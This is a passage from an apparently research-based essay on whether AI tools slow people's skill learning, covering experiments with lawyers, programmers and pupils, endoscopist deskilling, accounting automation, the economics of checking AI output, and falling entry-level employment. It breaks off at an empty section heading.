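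Ordinary records of output cannot separate better performance with AI from learning. Measuring learning requires a test without the tool and a comparison with people who never had it. Suppose a trainee scores 50 out of 100 before getting an AI tool, 75 while using it, and 55 without it three months later. The drop from 75 to 55 does not mean that the trainee has lost any skill, because the 75 was scored with the tool's help. The rise from 50 to 55 could come from ordinary practice rather than the tool. If similar trainees without the tool went from 50 to 60 over the same period, the tool raised performance by 15 points but left the trainee's skill 5 points lower than it would otherwise have been, although it still rose.

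Researchers also have to assign the tool at random, because people who choose to use AI may be keener than others, or may be struggling, and so would have scored differently even without it.

Poor work with AI is not evidence of lost skill either. Tsipursky describes an experiment in which 758 people worked on management consulting tasks. On one problem the researchers chose because AI handled it badly, those with AI were 19% less likely to find the right answer. They may have trusted bad advice, but the researchers did not test whether they had become worse consultants.

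*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) distinguishes more fully between what AI teaches medical novices and how much it helps them while they make a diagnosis. In an experiment at a large Chinese teaching hospital, some novices had AI only during training, some only during diagnosis, some at both stages and some at neither.

### A drafting assistant for patent lawyers

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of the three experiments, which lasted three months and involved 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. David Autor is an MIT economist who also studied how computers changed office jobs. A patent's claims are the sentences that define what it protects, and lawyers need years of supervised practice to write claims that will hold up in court.

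According to a detailed Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a random draw within each firm gave 90 lawyers an AI drafting assistant and left 43 without one. The assistant could rewrite a passage, insert new text, comment on a draft as an editor or expert might, and look for inconsistencies. After about 10 days and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted part of a patent from notes and drawings of an imaginary invention. Only the lawyers given the assistant could use AI.

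Two lawyers from an outside firm graded each draft without knowing who had used the assistant. They scored it for accuracy, completeness, clarity, how well it would stand up in court, and how broadly it worded the claims within the rules. Drafts by lawyers with the assistant scored 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90. The smaller gain would move a lawyer up about 10 places in a ranking of 100. Junior lawyers, defined as those with less than seven years' experience, gained more than senior ones.

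At the end, everyone worked without AI to correct a patent draft with errors of substance and style, and to list its strengths and weaknesses. Patent lawyers check each other's drafts for words such as "must" and "essential", which can needlessly narrow an invention's protection. Seniors who had used the assistant for three months scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who had not. Juniors with the assistant did no better on average than juniors without it. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* adds that the juniors' scores split, with more strong and more weak results, so some may have learned a good deal while others fell behind.

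In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". He says this is because only lawyers who already understood the basics of the work could use the tool to improve their skills.

The result suggests that the juniors with AI kept learning, about as fast as the juniors who spent the same three months practising without it. The seniors with AI improved more than their peers.

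Even that is uncertain, because only 24 juniors took the test without AI, seven of them in the control group. A rough calculation from these numbers gives a margin of error of about 0.9 sd, so the juniors could have gained as much as the seniors or lost as much. The same method gives a margin of about 0.5 sd for the seniors, so their gain is also uncertain, though the paper's own statistical methods may be more precise. About a third of the lawyers dropped out before the end, but the share was similar with and without the assistant.

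The two results also concern different tasks. The lawyers used AI for drafting, but the test without AI covered reviewing, which is closer to seniors' daily work. Some juniors may have become better at drafting without becoming better at reviewing. The experiment could not detect this because those with the assistant never had to draft without it.

### Google's part in the patent study

Google developed the assistant, ran the study and paid its direct costs. According to Lichtenberg, six of the seven authors work for Google, and the seventh, Autor, is a visiting fellow there. All 11 law firms draft patents for Google. MIT's committee on research with human subjects decided that MIT was not engaged in the research. Google describes the paper as independent research that Autor did as part of his fellowship.

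The study's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), gives two reasons for making the AI group twice as large as the control group: the difficulty of recruiting participants and "Google product user acquisition goals". This left few junior lawyers in the control group. The registered plan also included up to 350 participants and reviewing tasks in both rounds, but the actual study had only one reviewing task, at the end. A reviewing task in the first round would have shown whether the two groups of juniors started at the same level.

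Outside lawyers graded the work blind, which limits how much Google's interest could have affected the scores. The finding that juniors gained no reviewing skill also does little to promote the product.

Reviewing may become more valuable as AI takes over more of the drafting. In Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former lawyers for Google and Meta report that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer patents drafted by AI to those drafted by people. These lawyers work or worked for companies that sell AI, but if they are right, clients will have less need for people who can draft patents and will still need people who can check them. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file under the US patent office's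 2024 guidance. For now, patent work still depends on reviewing, a skill that juniors with AI did not improve any faster than those without it.

### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Everyone in the patent study had some experience of the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens when people use AI to do something new to them. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells AI for programming. The 52 participants used the programming language Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once.

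Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. The first was a timer that kept counting while other parts of the program ran, and the second fetched records and dealt with any that were missing. Half had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write both programs in full if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, that tested whether they could explain concepts, read code and find errors, the skills that Shen and Tamkin considered most important for checking code written by AI.

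Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The paper itself gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Either way, the gap was large, at about 0.74 standard deviations. It was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors while programming and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to recognise them.

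Participants with the AI assistant took about 23 minutes and those without it about 25, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Everyone with AI finished both programs, but four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The time saving was small partly because of how the researchers set up the task. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster, largely because the others got stuck on details of Python that had nothing to do with Trio. Shen and Tamkin added hints about those details for the main study. In ordinary work such obstacles remain, so AI would probably save more time. Anthropic found in other research that AI can cut the time for some tasks by 80%, but those were mostly tasks for which people already had the skills.

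In the pilot on the first recruitment platform, about a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. Employers who want beginners to practise without AI may have the same problem.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the participants and sorted those with AI into six groups by how they used it.

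| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
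| Asked for code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. People who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who left everything to the assistant.

These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with. If so, telling others to do the same would help less than the table suggests. To test this, researchers would have to run an experiment that assigns people to different ways of using AI.

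The assistant was also less capable than the coding tools of 2026, many of which write, run and correct whole programs with little guidance. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to reduce learning further, because users no longer need to work out what to ask. Some participants in their study reread the instructions and rewrote their questions several times, which may have helped them understand the task.

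### A chatbot and a tutor in mathematics lessons

The programmers could choose whether to ask for answers or explanations. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested whether a tool could make that choice for its users. They ran the experiment at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes took part, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

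Some pupils practised without AI. Others had a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, which would give them the answers. A third group had a tutor version of the same AI, which gave hints but not the solution. All of them then took an exam without AI.

Pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the control group, and those with the tutor solved 127% more. The control group must have solved fewer than half of the problems, because a score of half or more could not rise by 127%. If it solved 40 out of 100, for instance, pupils with the chatbot solved about 59 and those with the tutor about 91.

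Compared with the control group, the chatbot group scored 17% lower in the exam and the tutor group scored about the same. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a summary from Stanford University, reports the researchers' explanation that pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch" during practice. A school that judged the tools by practice scores would have thought both were very successful, but neither improved exam results.

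Pupils who used the tutor avoided the harm but became no better at mathematics than pupils who practised as usual. The hints probably made the practice problems easier without teaching pupils to solve problems unaided.

Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they could learn. The programmers seem to have judged their own learning better, since the group without AI correctly reported having learned more. People who misjudge their own skill are less likely to do extra practice or ask for help.

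### Prior knowledge and the design of the tool

The three experiments fit the explanation that how much people learn from AI may depend on what they already know. A senior lawyer can tell a good suggestion from a bad one and learn from the difference, while a pupil who does not yet understand a type of problem can only accept or ignore the chatbot's answer. *When AI performs, what remains?* cites a survey of 319 office workers and other professionals that is consistent with this explanation. People who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, and those who trusted their own abilities more reported more of it.

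More than half of the programmers had been coding for at least seven years, the length of time that made a patent lawyer senior. Yet at every level of experience, those with AI did worse on the quiz on average. The programmers did not know Trio. Only experience of the task itself seems to protect learning, so even senior staff may learn less with AI when their work changes.

People don't always need prior knowledge to learn from AI. The newest support agents learned a lot from their AI assistant, perhaps because they could see how customers reacted to its suggestions.

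Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned pupils to the chatbot or the tutor, so the difference in exam scores probably came from the tools. The evidence on lawyers' experience is weaker in this respect, because researchers can't randomly assign seven years of experience. Senior lawyers also differ from juniors in other ways, such as how much reviewing they do, so prior knowledge is a plausible but unproven reason for their gain.

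Two more recent experiments suggest that how people use AI matters. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), students who tried a problem before asking AI, or checked and corrected its answers, tended to do better in a later exam. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) studied people playing the board game Othello, first with an AI adviser and then alone. One participant asked only where to move, then typed "now?" four times. The adviser named good moves with brief reasons, but the player showed no sign of trying to understand the game.

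Some of these habits may become rarer as AI improves. In the study of students, nobody learned by correcting the AI's mistakes in Python, because GPT-4o made almost none. A more accurate tool gives users less practice at checking, though it also makes checking less necessary.

An older experiment had a more encouraging result. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared 274 people who practised mathematics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's hints and by 1.85% without help. The effects of ChatGPT's and the tutors' hints were not clearly different. This does not necessarily contradict the Turkish study. The participants received hints rather than a chatbot that would solve the problems for them. The control group also had no help, whereas the Turkish pupils had ordinary lessons,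 so AI may well improve learning more than no help does, but no more than ordinary lessons do.

If tool design matters this much, companies could preserve skill by choosing tools that make people think, but they have little reason to if they judge tools by current output. According to *When AI performs, what remains?*, tools that deliberately slow users down make them less likely to rely on bad advice, but users like them less. In the Turkish school, the tutor led to better practice scores and exam results than the chatbot, so output and learning did not conflict. At work they often will, because clients pay for the finished patent whether or not the lawyer learned from writing it.

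### From three months to a working life

The programmers used AI for at most 35 minutes, the pupils for four lessons and the lawyers for three months. Careers last about 40 years, so the experiments could miss effects that build up over time. A pupil who does not learn algebra properly, for example, will struggle with later topics that depend on it. But people may catch up once they need a skill, as the grocery pickers may have done after losing their AI tool.

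How much output a firm would lose depends on whether AI slows learning or stops it. If a lawyer normally needs seven years to reach a senior's level, and learning with AI is only 80% as fast, the lawyer would need almost nine years (7 ÷ 0.8 = 8.75). A firm might accept that delay in return for better drafts from the second week onwards. But if lawyers who learn with AI never get beyond the level of a fourth-year junior, the firm will eventually run out of people who can review difficult patents. A three-month study cannot distinguish slower learning from learning that eventually stops.

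None of the three experiments showed anyone losing a skill they already had. Those who did worse had gained less new knowledge than the control group. In each case, output rose or at least held up while skill grew more slowly. Skill per worker would fall only if this continued until the people who learned less replaced those who learned more.

Newer AI could change the results in either direction, because a better model can explain a concept more clearly but can also finish more of the work before the user has thought about it. The pupils used a model from 2023, the programmers used one from 2024, and the lawyers' assistant, which Google updated during the study, is now behind the best. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of university students, found no clear difference in learning between shorter and longer courses, or between ChatGPT's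 versions 3.5 and 4. This is only weak evidence that no difference exists, and both versions are far less capable than current AI.

Long studies will struggle to keep up with changes in AI tools. Researchers could test lawyers who began work in 2025 every year until 2032, when they will count as senior by the patent study's definition. But the assistant that the study's lawyers used never became a separate product. According to the Korean summary, Google has already built its features into other tools, including Gemini Notebook.

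## Accountants and endoscopists: whether people can supervise work they no longer do

Experienced workers may also lose their skills, and with them the ability to supervise the machines that now do the work. Engineers and psychologists worried about this long before AI reached offices.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem of supervising work that people no longer do in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automated the tasks they could and left the rest to people. The operator then had to watch the automatic system and take over if it failed, and automation made both jobs harder.

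An operator who only watches an automated plant loses the fine timing that comes from daily practice and takes longer to remember how the plant behaves. But operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, and the work then needs more skill than normal. Operators who had once run the plant by hand could draw on that experience, but their successors would not have it.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Experiments have shown that even a motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which hardly anything happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if a firm installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge which of its decisions are wrong.

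Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. But a simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response would work.

### Seven years of automatic accounts

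In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem at a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which they call AccComp. Some of its accountants kept records of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, cars and machinery. These assets lose value over time, which firms record as depreciation. In AccComp's country, the tax rules for depreciation differ from the accounting rules, so accountants have to track the difference between the two figures from year to year. If they don't, the difference builds up and becomes hard to trace.

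In 2008 the firm bought conventional software, not AI, that did this for them. It calculated the depreciation, filled in reports that looked just like the tax office's form, and received updates when the law changed. The frequent errors in the reports stopped.

The accountants gradually stopped checking the reports, although they were legally responsible for them. When the tax office had questions, one accountant pasted in the answers the program suggested. The program could explain its calculations, but staff rarely used this feature. The firm had one employee keep up with the rules and teach them to the others. An accountant recalled often tuning out during those sessions, since the software already handled the rules.

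In 2015 managers replaced the program with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's IT. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. The employee who knew the rules best left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences, a step the old program had done automatically and some of the staff did not know about.

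AccComp had to call in consultants from the program's maker to find and correct the errors. The accountants then studied tax law, worked out from old files how the program had done its calculations, and attended newly compulsory training. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe the accountants' loss of skill as a vicious circle. The program saved effort and made no visible mistakes, so they paid less attention to what it did. As they forgot more, the work became harder to do without it. Managers saw good results and had no obvious reason to insist on training.

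The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of them at AccComp. The researchers had gone there to study automation in general and came across the lost skills by accident. Nobody had tested the accountants before, during or after the years with the program, so the study relies on what they remembered, and only four of them had experienced the loss first-hand. Two of the accountants had joined around the time the program arrived and never learned the finer points of the work, so forgetting explains only part of the gap. One person also held most of the firm's expertise, and their departure would have caused trouble even if the others had forgotten less.

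AccComp's experience is better evidence that people cannot take over a machine's work than that they cannot supervise it. Managers chose to withdraw the program, which had not failed. As far as the interviews show, it made no mistakes in seven years, so the accountants' lax checking did no visible harm while it was running. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still thought the software highly beneficial and blamed the trouble on complacency.

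The manager may well have been right about the benefits. The program saved the firm time for seven years. Dropping it led to roughly two years of disruption and relearning, which the firm could have avoided by keeping it. The study does not quantify the time saved or the disruption. The skill also remained in the economy, because the program's maker still employed people who understood the rules. Their knowledge could serve many firms at once, much as a few mechanics served many mills in industrialising England.

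### Colonoscopies with and without AI

A study of Polish doctors is more quantitative and involves AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

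*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) used records from four centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen during examinations. As part of a trial, the AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after AI arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

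| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5 points). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most. A comment published alongside the study, quoted in Healthcare in Europe (2025), called the finding the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, the loss of a skill that doctors once had.

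One reason for caution is that the trial assigned AI by date only after AI was introduced, so the comparison with the earlier period is a simple before-and-after one. The centres may also have seen different kinds of patients in the second period, because Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in that period, against 795 in the first. The researchers also did not know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients, or how long the doctors had spent looking for growths.

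The fall was also uneven. It was largest at the centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7%, as would be expected if that rate was partly due to luck. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, and the men's fall is small enough to be due to chance. With so few doctors, one or two could account for much of the result. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, so doctors may mainly have missed less serious growths. Lenharo quotes Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, as saying that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

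Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They did almost as many examinations without AI as before, and they still guided the camera themselves when the AI was on, so they were still getting plenty of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected a computer's help.

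Lost attention may be easier to restore than lost knowledge, which AccComp's accountants took about two years to rebuild. But it is harder to prevent by the method Bainbridge suggested, which was to work without automation for a short period in each shift. The Polish doctors worked without AI in almost half of their examinations, and their detection rate still fell.

The study also raises doubts about whether AI improved the doctors' work at all. Before AI was introduced, their detection rate was 28.4%. Afterwards, it was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without. A manager who looked only at the later figures would conclude that AI helped. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance, but there is no sign in these figures that AI made up for the decline. Twenty earlier randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. Budzyń and colleagues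 suspect that part of that gain arose because doctors in the trials were less careful when AI was off.

If they are right, skill or attention fell in the Polish centres without any gain in results, which is worse than weak decoupling. This would probably not show up in output statistics, because they are largely based on the number of examinations, regardless of what the doctor finds.

### Checking as a bottleneck

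Supervision could also limit the growth of a whole economy. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that checking becomes the scarce input once AI makes most work cheap to produce. Checking would then be a *bottleneck task*, one that production requires and that limits total output when people do it slowly or badly. Suppose an AI can write 10,000 reports a week, the staff can check 1,000, and clients accept only checked reports. A faster AI would not increase output, but checking twice as fast would double it.

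Catalini and colleagues write the cost of checking a task as:

c = w × t / S

Here w is the checker's pay, S is the checker's experience, and t is the time it takes for a mistake to come to light, which is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for a bad investment. Waiting adds to the cost because someone remains responsible for the result in the meantime. The formula divides by S because an experienced person can often foresee the outcome, which lowers the cost. A firm has the work checked only if c is less than what it is willing to spend.

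In this model, people gain experience through practice and lose it over time. In the long run, their experience is proportional to the hours they spend doing the work or practising it in exercises. Suppose a check costs €100 and the firm would pay up to €300 for it. If automation takes over three quarters of the work and nobody does exercises, experience eventually falls to a quarter of its old level. With pay unchanged, a check then costs €400, so the firm stops checking even though the machine is no more reliable than before. If exercises raised total practice to half its old level, a check would cost €200 and be worth doing again.

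Hiring a checker with twice the experience halves the time each check takes, but raises its cost if that person earns more than twice as much. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to keep expert checkers mainly where mistakes are expensive for the firm itself, as in healthcare and finance. Elsewhere, a firm can save money by using unchecked work and leaving its customers or the public to deal with the mistakes. Measured output could then grow rapidly while the economy produced much less of real use, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Hollow Economy".

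This is a theory, and it does not measure how far checking limits output today. Other evidence is limited. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) found that students and academic staff became less confident that they could prove an AI's answer correct on hard problems, but the pilot had no control group and at most 36 people per round.

The theory also assumes, too strongly, that machine work adds nothing to real output if people cannot affordably check it. Work can be correct without anyone checking it, as AccComp's tax reports apparently were for seven years.

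Checking work also doesn't always require the skill to do it. Catalini and colleagues give the example of mathematical proofs, which people can confirm are right without knowing how the AI found them. A computer can check a proof line by line if it is written in a suitable formal language, so people who had forgotten how to find proofs could still know which ones to trust.

### When better machines need less checking

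Supervision matters less if machines make fewer mistakes. Suppose software processes 10,000 invoices and gets 200 of them (2%) wrong. A skilled checker who catches 80% of the errors leaves 40, while a deskilled checker who catches 30% leaves 140. The table shows how these numbers change as the software improves.

| Software's error rate | Errors with no checker | Errors left by a deskilled checker | Errors left by a skilled checker |
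|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 140 | 40 |
| 0.57% | 57 | 40 | 11 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 14 | 4 |

Once the new software's error rate falls to about 0.57%, the deskilled checker does as well as the skilled one did with the old software. At 0.2%, the firm has fewer errors with no checker than it used to have with a skilled one. People may well stop paying attention when errors are this rare, as Bainbridge warned, but if the deskilled checker stopped catching errors altogether, only six more would get through.

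The checker's skill prevented 100 errors per 10,000 invoices with the old software, but prevents only 10 with the new. If each error costs the firm €50, the value of that skill falls from €5,000 to €500. If maintaining the skill costs €2,000 in training and practice, the firm would pay for it with the old software but not with the new.

Machines can also check other machines. In Catalini and colleagues' model, automated checking becomes cheaper as computing power grows and can eventually cost less than any human expert. Bainbridge preferred automatic alarms to human watchers for rare faults. If a second program catches 80% of the 20 remaining errors, it leaves four, the same number as the skilled person.

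But two programs may have the same weaknesses, especially if they were trained on similar data. Suppose neither program can recognise 15 of the 20 errors. The second program then catches 80% of the other five, which is four, and leaves 16. If the firm believes its checking program catches 80% of all errors, it will infer from those four that there were five in total and that only one is left. Catalini and colleagues worry about this false confidence more than about the errors themselves. The firm could reduce the risk by using different kinds of programs or by comparing invoices with bank records.

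Fewer errors may also do more damage. As a firm comes to trust its software, it may let the software approve payments as well as record them. If each error then costs €5,000 instead of €50, the deskilled checker's 14 errors cost €70,000, ten times as much as the 140 did with the old software. Skill is then worth more than before, even though the software has improved. A low average error rate also doesn't rule out rare disasters. With 10,000 invoices a month, an error rate of 0.2% could mean 20 errors every month, or it could mean none for 49 months and then 1,000 in a single month, to be handled by staff who had seen no errors for four years.

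Errors like these can affect many firms at once if they all use the same system. The maker of AccComp's program sent its customers updates whenever tax law changed, so one wrong rule could have spoiled many firms' reports. Those firms could not then have easily borrowed staff from one another to correct the reports. But people are more likely to notice a fault on that scale, and the maker can fix it everywhere with another update.

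The invoice example also assumes that someone can tell whether an invoice is wrong. Nobody can tell whether a ten-year business strategy is wrong on the day an AI proposes it. Catalini and colleagues point out that an AI could meet every quarterly target while causing a failure that appears years later. If nobody can judge the work, nobody knows whether the error rate is 2% or 0.2%, so a firm cannot use a low error rate as a reason to stop checking. But an experienced manager may be no better than an inexperienced one at recognising a bad strategy, in which case keeping managers skilled would not provide much of a check.

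People who can judge the work do not have to check all of it. An auditor could estimate the software's error rate from a sample of 2,000 invoices, which would contain about 40 errors at a rate of 2% and about four at 0.2%. A skilled auditor who catches 80% of errors would find about 32 at the higher rate and three at the lower, and could easily tell the two rates apart. A deskilled auditor who catches 30% would find only about 12 of the 40 and might report an error rate of 0.6% instead of 2%, so the firm would trust the software too much.

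A firm that relies on sampling therefore needs very few skilled people, but it depends heavily on them. They need enough practice to stay skilled, and the firm needs more than one of them. AccComp had only one employee whose job was to know the rules, and that employee left just after the program was withdrawn.

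## Entry-level office jobs: what growth loses if beginners are no longer trained

A firm that keeps only a few skilled people to check its machines must eventually replace those people when they leave. Lawyers, accountants and programmers have usually learned their trade in entry-level jobs, doing routine work for experienced colleagues. AI now does much of that work. If firms hire fewer beginners as a result, output may rise at first and then grow more slowly, because fewer people become experts.

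### Young workers on American payrolls

In August 2025, the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reported a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The latest version, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), puts the gap at 19%. Brynjolfsson also worked on the study of support agents.

The data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms with more than 26 million workers. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers divided occupations into five groups by an estimate of how much of their work language models could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young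 workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

Part of the rise from 13% to 19% comes from a change of method, because the earlier figure was adjusted for changes that affected whole firms. By the newer, simpler measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment at all ages grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, with no sign of general job losses. Young people have lost out mainly because firms hire fewer of them, not because firms dismiss more. Those who never get a first job miss the training it would have given them.

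The falls in employment were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. Experienced workers also did better in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. Base pay grew at a similar rate in jobs more and less exposed to AI, though the data leave out bonuses and shares.

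The decline has continued, at a varying pace. ADP Research found that in June 2026 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI was 4.3% lower than a year before. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reported a 3% fall for July, the 34th month in a row of year-on-year decline. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's October update, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen over the year by 5.4% for young women and 3.1% for young men. But young women's employment had also fallen by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth, which AI is unlikely to explain.

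### Is AI the cause?

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides AI, including how strongly they respond to interest rates. Rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for this response made almost no difference to the gap, which kept widening after rates had peaked. However, their measure of the response comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected offices.

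The pandemic explains part of the fall. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. That gain had disappeared by November 2022. Relative employment then fell by about another 17 points, for a total drop of about 30 since mid-2020, and this later fall needs another explanation.

Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes more of a difference, narrowing the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 18 points to 9. The most exposed jobs employ many graduates, and employers may have become less keen to hire them if pupils and students learned less during the pandemic. But this adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect. AI is especially good at the knowledge that people learn from books and courses, so employers may want fewer young graduates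 because of AI.

Researchers also disagree about the role of remote work, which may make beginners harder to train because they seldom meet their colleagues. Lambert and Schindler, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found in online career profiles and job advertisements that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. In the payroll data, the link remained after a similar adjustment for remote work.

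A large national survey shows a much smaller gap than the payroll data. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 2.2 percentage points in the survey, a difference that could be due to chance, and by 13.2 points in the payroll data. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and differ most in education, health care and public administration. The evidence is therefore strongest for the office jobs most relevant here, but the 19% should not be applied to the whole economy. The payroll sample also leaves out new firms, where some of the missing beginners may have found work.

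Several other studies, including Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), have found no widespread fall in employment in exposed occupations. But a change among beginners is easy to miss in studies of total employment, because 22- to 25-year-olds held only 7.4% of the jobs in the payroll sample in 2022. Tucker, at the US Census Bureau, found broadly similar patterns by age and industry in government records. However, Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT was released.

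Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI caused the fall. The original 13% came from estimates that allow for changes affecting whole firms, and those estimates have become more sensitive to the choice of method. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that with the fullest set of controls, the fall becomes statistically clear only in 2024, and that earlier declines probably had other causes. AI has probably contributed since then, but nobody has shown how much.

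### How beginners pay for their training

The loss of growth depends on what beginners would have learned. Ide models a career as two equal halves. In the first, a beginner does routine tasks for an expert and picks up the expert's tacit knowledge. In the second, the beginner has become an expert and may train others. A junior investment banker, for instance, fills in financial models and checks documents. The senior banker decides which model suits the deal and notices when a figure looks wrong, and the junior learns this judgement by working alongside the senior.

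Beginners would often be willing to pay for such a place, but they usually have no savings. They cannot easily borrow either, because a lender cannot check what they have learned or repossess it if they fail to repay. Instead, they accept long hours for their wage. Junior investment bankers routinely work 100 to 110 hours a week. But wages cannot fall below zero, which limits what a beginner can offer.

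Suppose that AI can do a year of routine work for €30,000. A beginner doing the same work for no wage would take up €40,000 of experts' time, but would gain training that raises later earnings by €50,000. The training is worth more than the extra €10,000 it would cost the firm to hire the beginner, but the firm will still choose AI because the beginner cannot pay the difference. If the work had cost €60,000 without a beginner, as it might have before AI, the firm would have hired one and could have paid a wage.

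Firms in Ide's model automate entry-level work too often because they compare the cost of a machine with the cost of a beginner, while most of the value of training the beginner goes to other people. Some of it goes to people not yet born, whom today's beginners would later have taught.

### Three long-run outcomes

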